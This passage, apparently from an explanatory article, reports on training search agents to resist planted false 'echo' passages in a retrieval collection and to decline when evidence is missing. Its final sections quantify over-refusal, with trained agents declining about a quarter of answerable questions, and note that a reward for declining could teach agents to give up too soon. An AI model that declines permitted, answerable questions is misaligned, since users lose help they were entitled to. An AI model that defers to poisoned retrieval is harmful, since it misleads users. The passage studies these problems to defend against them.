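| Retrieved the original passage, eight false echoes | 5.1% → 22.5% | 7.1% → 25.8% | 10.8% → 26.5% |
| Correct, eight false echoes | 2.8% → 12.4% | 5.5% → 16.7% | 3.8% → 17.2% |
| Declined when the evidence was missing | 36.3% → 37.5% | 49.2% → 37.6% | 5.0% → 52.5% |

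Deference with eight echoes fell by about half but was still 29% to 31%. The trained agents also missed the original passage on about three-quarters of the questions and answered at most 17.2% correctly, so when they resisted the false echoes, they often gave no answer or a different wrong one.

The penalty mainly affected whether the agent declined to answer, not how often it deferred. With *λ* set to 0, Qwen2.5-7B deferred 29.3% of the time, about the same as before, but declined only 20.6% of questions with missing evidence. Much of the reduction in deference came from the imitation stage, which used examples of persistent searching. Without that stage, the model deferred 69.4% of the time, more than the untrained model. Imitation alone brought the rate down to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it further.

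The improvement depended on which model wrote the echoes. Qwen3-32B wrote those used in training. When it also wrote the test echoes, Qwen2.5-7B deferred 19.0% of the time with eight echoes, compared with 38.8% when Phi-4, a model from a different family, wrote them. The agents may therefore have learned something about the style of the training echoes, although they could not use it to tell true echoes from false ones. The results carried over to two other search systems, where deference with eight echoes was 29.4% and 25.1%.

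Adding TrustRAG, a filter that looks for clusters of similar passages and removes suspicious ones, reduced deference with eight echoes to 12.8%. Such a filter can also remove good evidence. When all eight echoes were true, it cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B without the new training from 51.7% to 25.1% on the Qwen3-32B test set.

The trained agent also loses accuracy, though less. On that test, it answered 44.2% of questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for Search-R1, an agent trained only on final answers. An agent that doesn't count echoes as evidence misses some questions it would have answered correctly by relying on them.

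*EchoSpec* also teaches agents a form of trust in authority. If someone edits the original passage to contain a false answer, the training rewards the false answer. This is reasonable as practice in accepting updates, since the agent can't tell whether the editor corrected the passage or damaged it. But the agent learns to rely on Wikipedia passages that give context over short claims that give none. A detailed false report from an invented research institute would not look like one of these echoes, and the tests included nothing like it.

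### Refusing too often

An agent that declines more questions when evidence is missing may simply be declining more questions overall. After training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% of those the collection could answer. Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases better, declining 52.5% and 25.0%.

Training an agent to decline also loses some correct answers on ordinary questions. Across seven standard question sets, the trained Qwen2.5-7B answered about three-quarters of the questions and got 47.1% of those right. That was 34.9% of all the questions, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, which almost never declines. Search-R1 correctly answered 22.1% of the questions that the trained agent declined. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which *λ* is meant to express.

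Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested this balance by asking 39 models each question twice, once with a passage that contained the necessary information and once with that information altered or removed. A model should answer when the passage contains the information and decline when it doesn't. Most models erred towards answering. Gemma 4 31B answered without sufficient evidence 23.0% of the time and declined despite sufficient evidence 7.5% of the time. Olmo 3 7B erred the other way, with corresponding rates of 12.2% and 48.4%. The test counts a right answer from memory as an error when the passage doesn't support it, so the rate of answering without sufficient evidence overstates how often models made something up.

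Reasoning before answering could make a model more likely to answer without sufficient evidence. Qwen3.5-27B did so 30.4% of the time when it replied directly and 53.5% when it reasoned first.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with GRPO on different mixtures of examples that called for an answer and examples that called for declining. A larger share of examples that called for declining led to fewer unsupported answers but more refusals of answerable questions. When the two kinds came from different datasets, models learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence. *EchoSpec* prevents this by making both kinds from the same question.

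This pairing is harder to arrange for a research agent on the live web. Yang and colleagues could remove an answer from a fixed copy of Wikipedia and search repeatedly to confirm that nothing related still revealed it. On the web, a failed search doesn't prove that the evidence is missing, so a reward for declining could reinforce giving up too soon. Developers could train agents on a stored copy of the web, but they would need to update it when facts change, as the solvent limit did.

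In a long report, the agent has to make this choice for each claim. A developer could score each claim by the same rule, with 1 if it is true, −*λ* if it is false and 0 if the agent leaves it out. With *λ* = 1, the agent would keep only claims that were more likely true than false. But a reader can't see what the agent left out. To favour "I found no current limit for this solvent" over silence, the developer would have to reward admitting the gap, and also stop agents from earning that reward for gaps they had never tried to fill.
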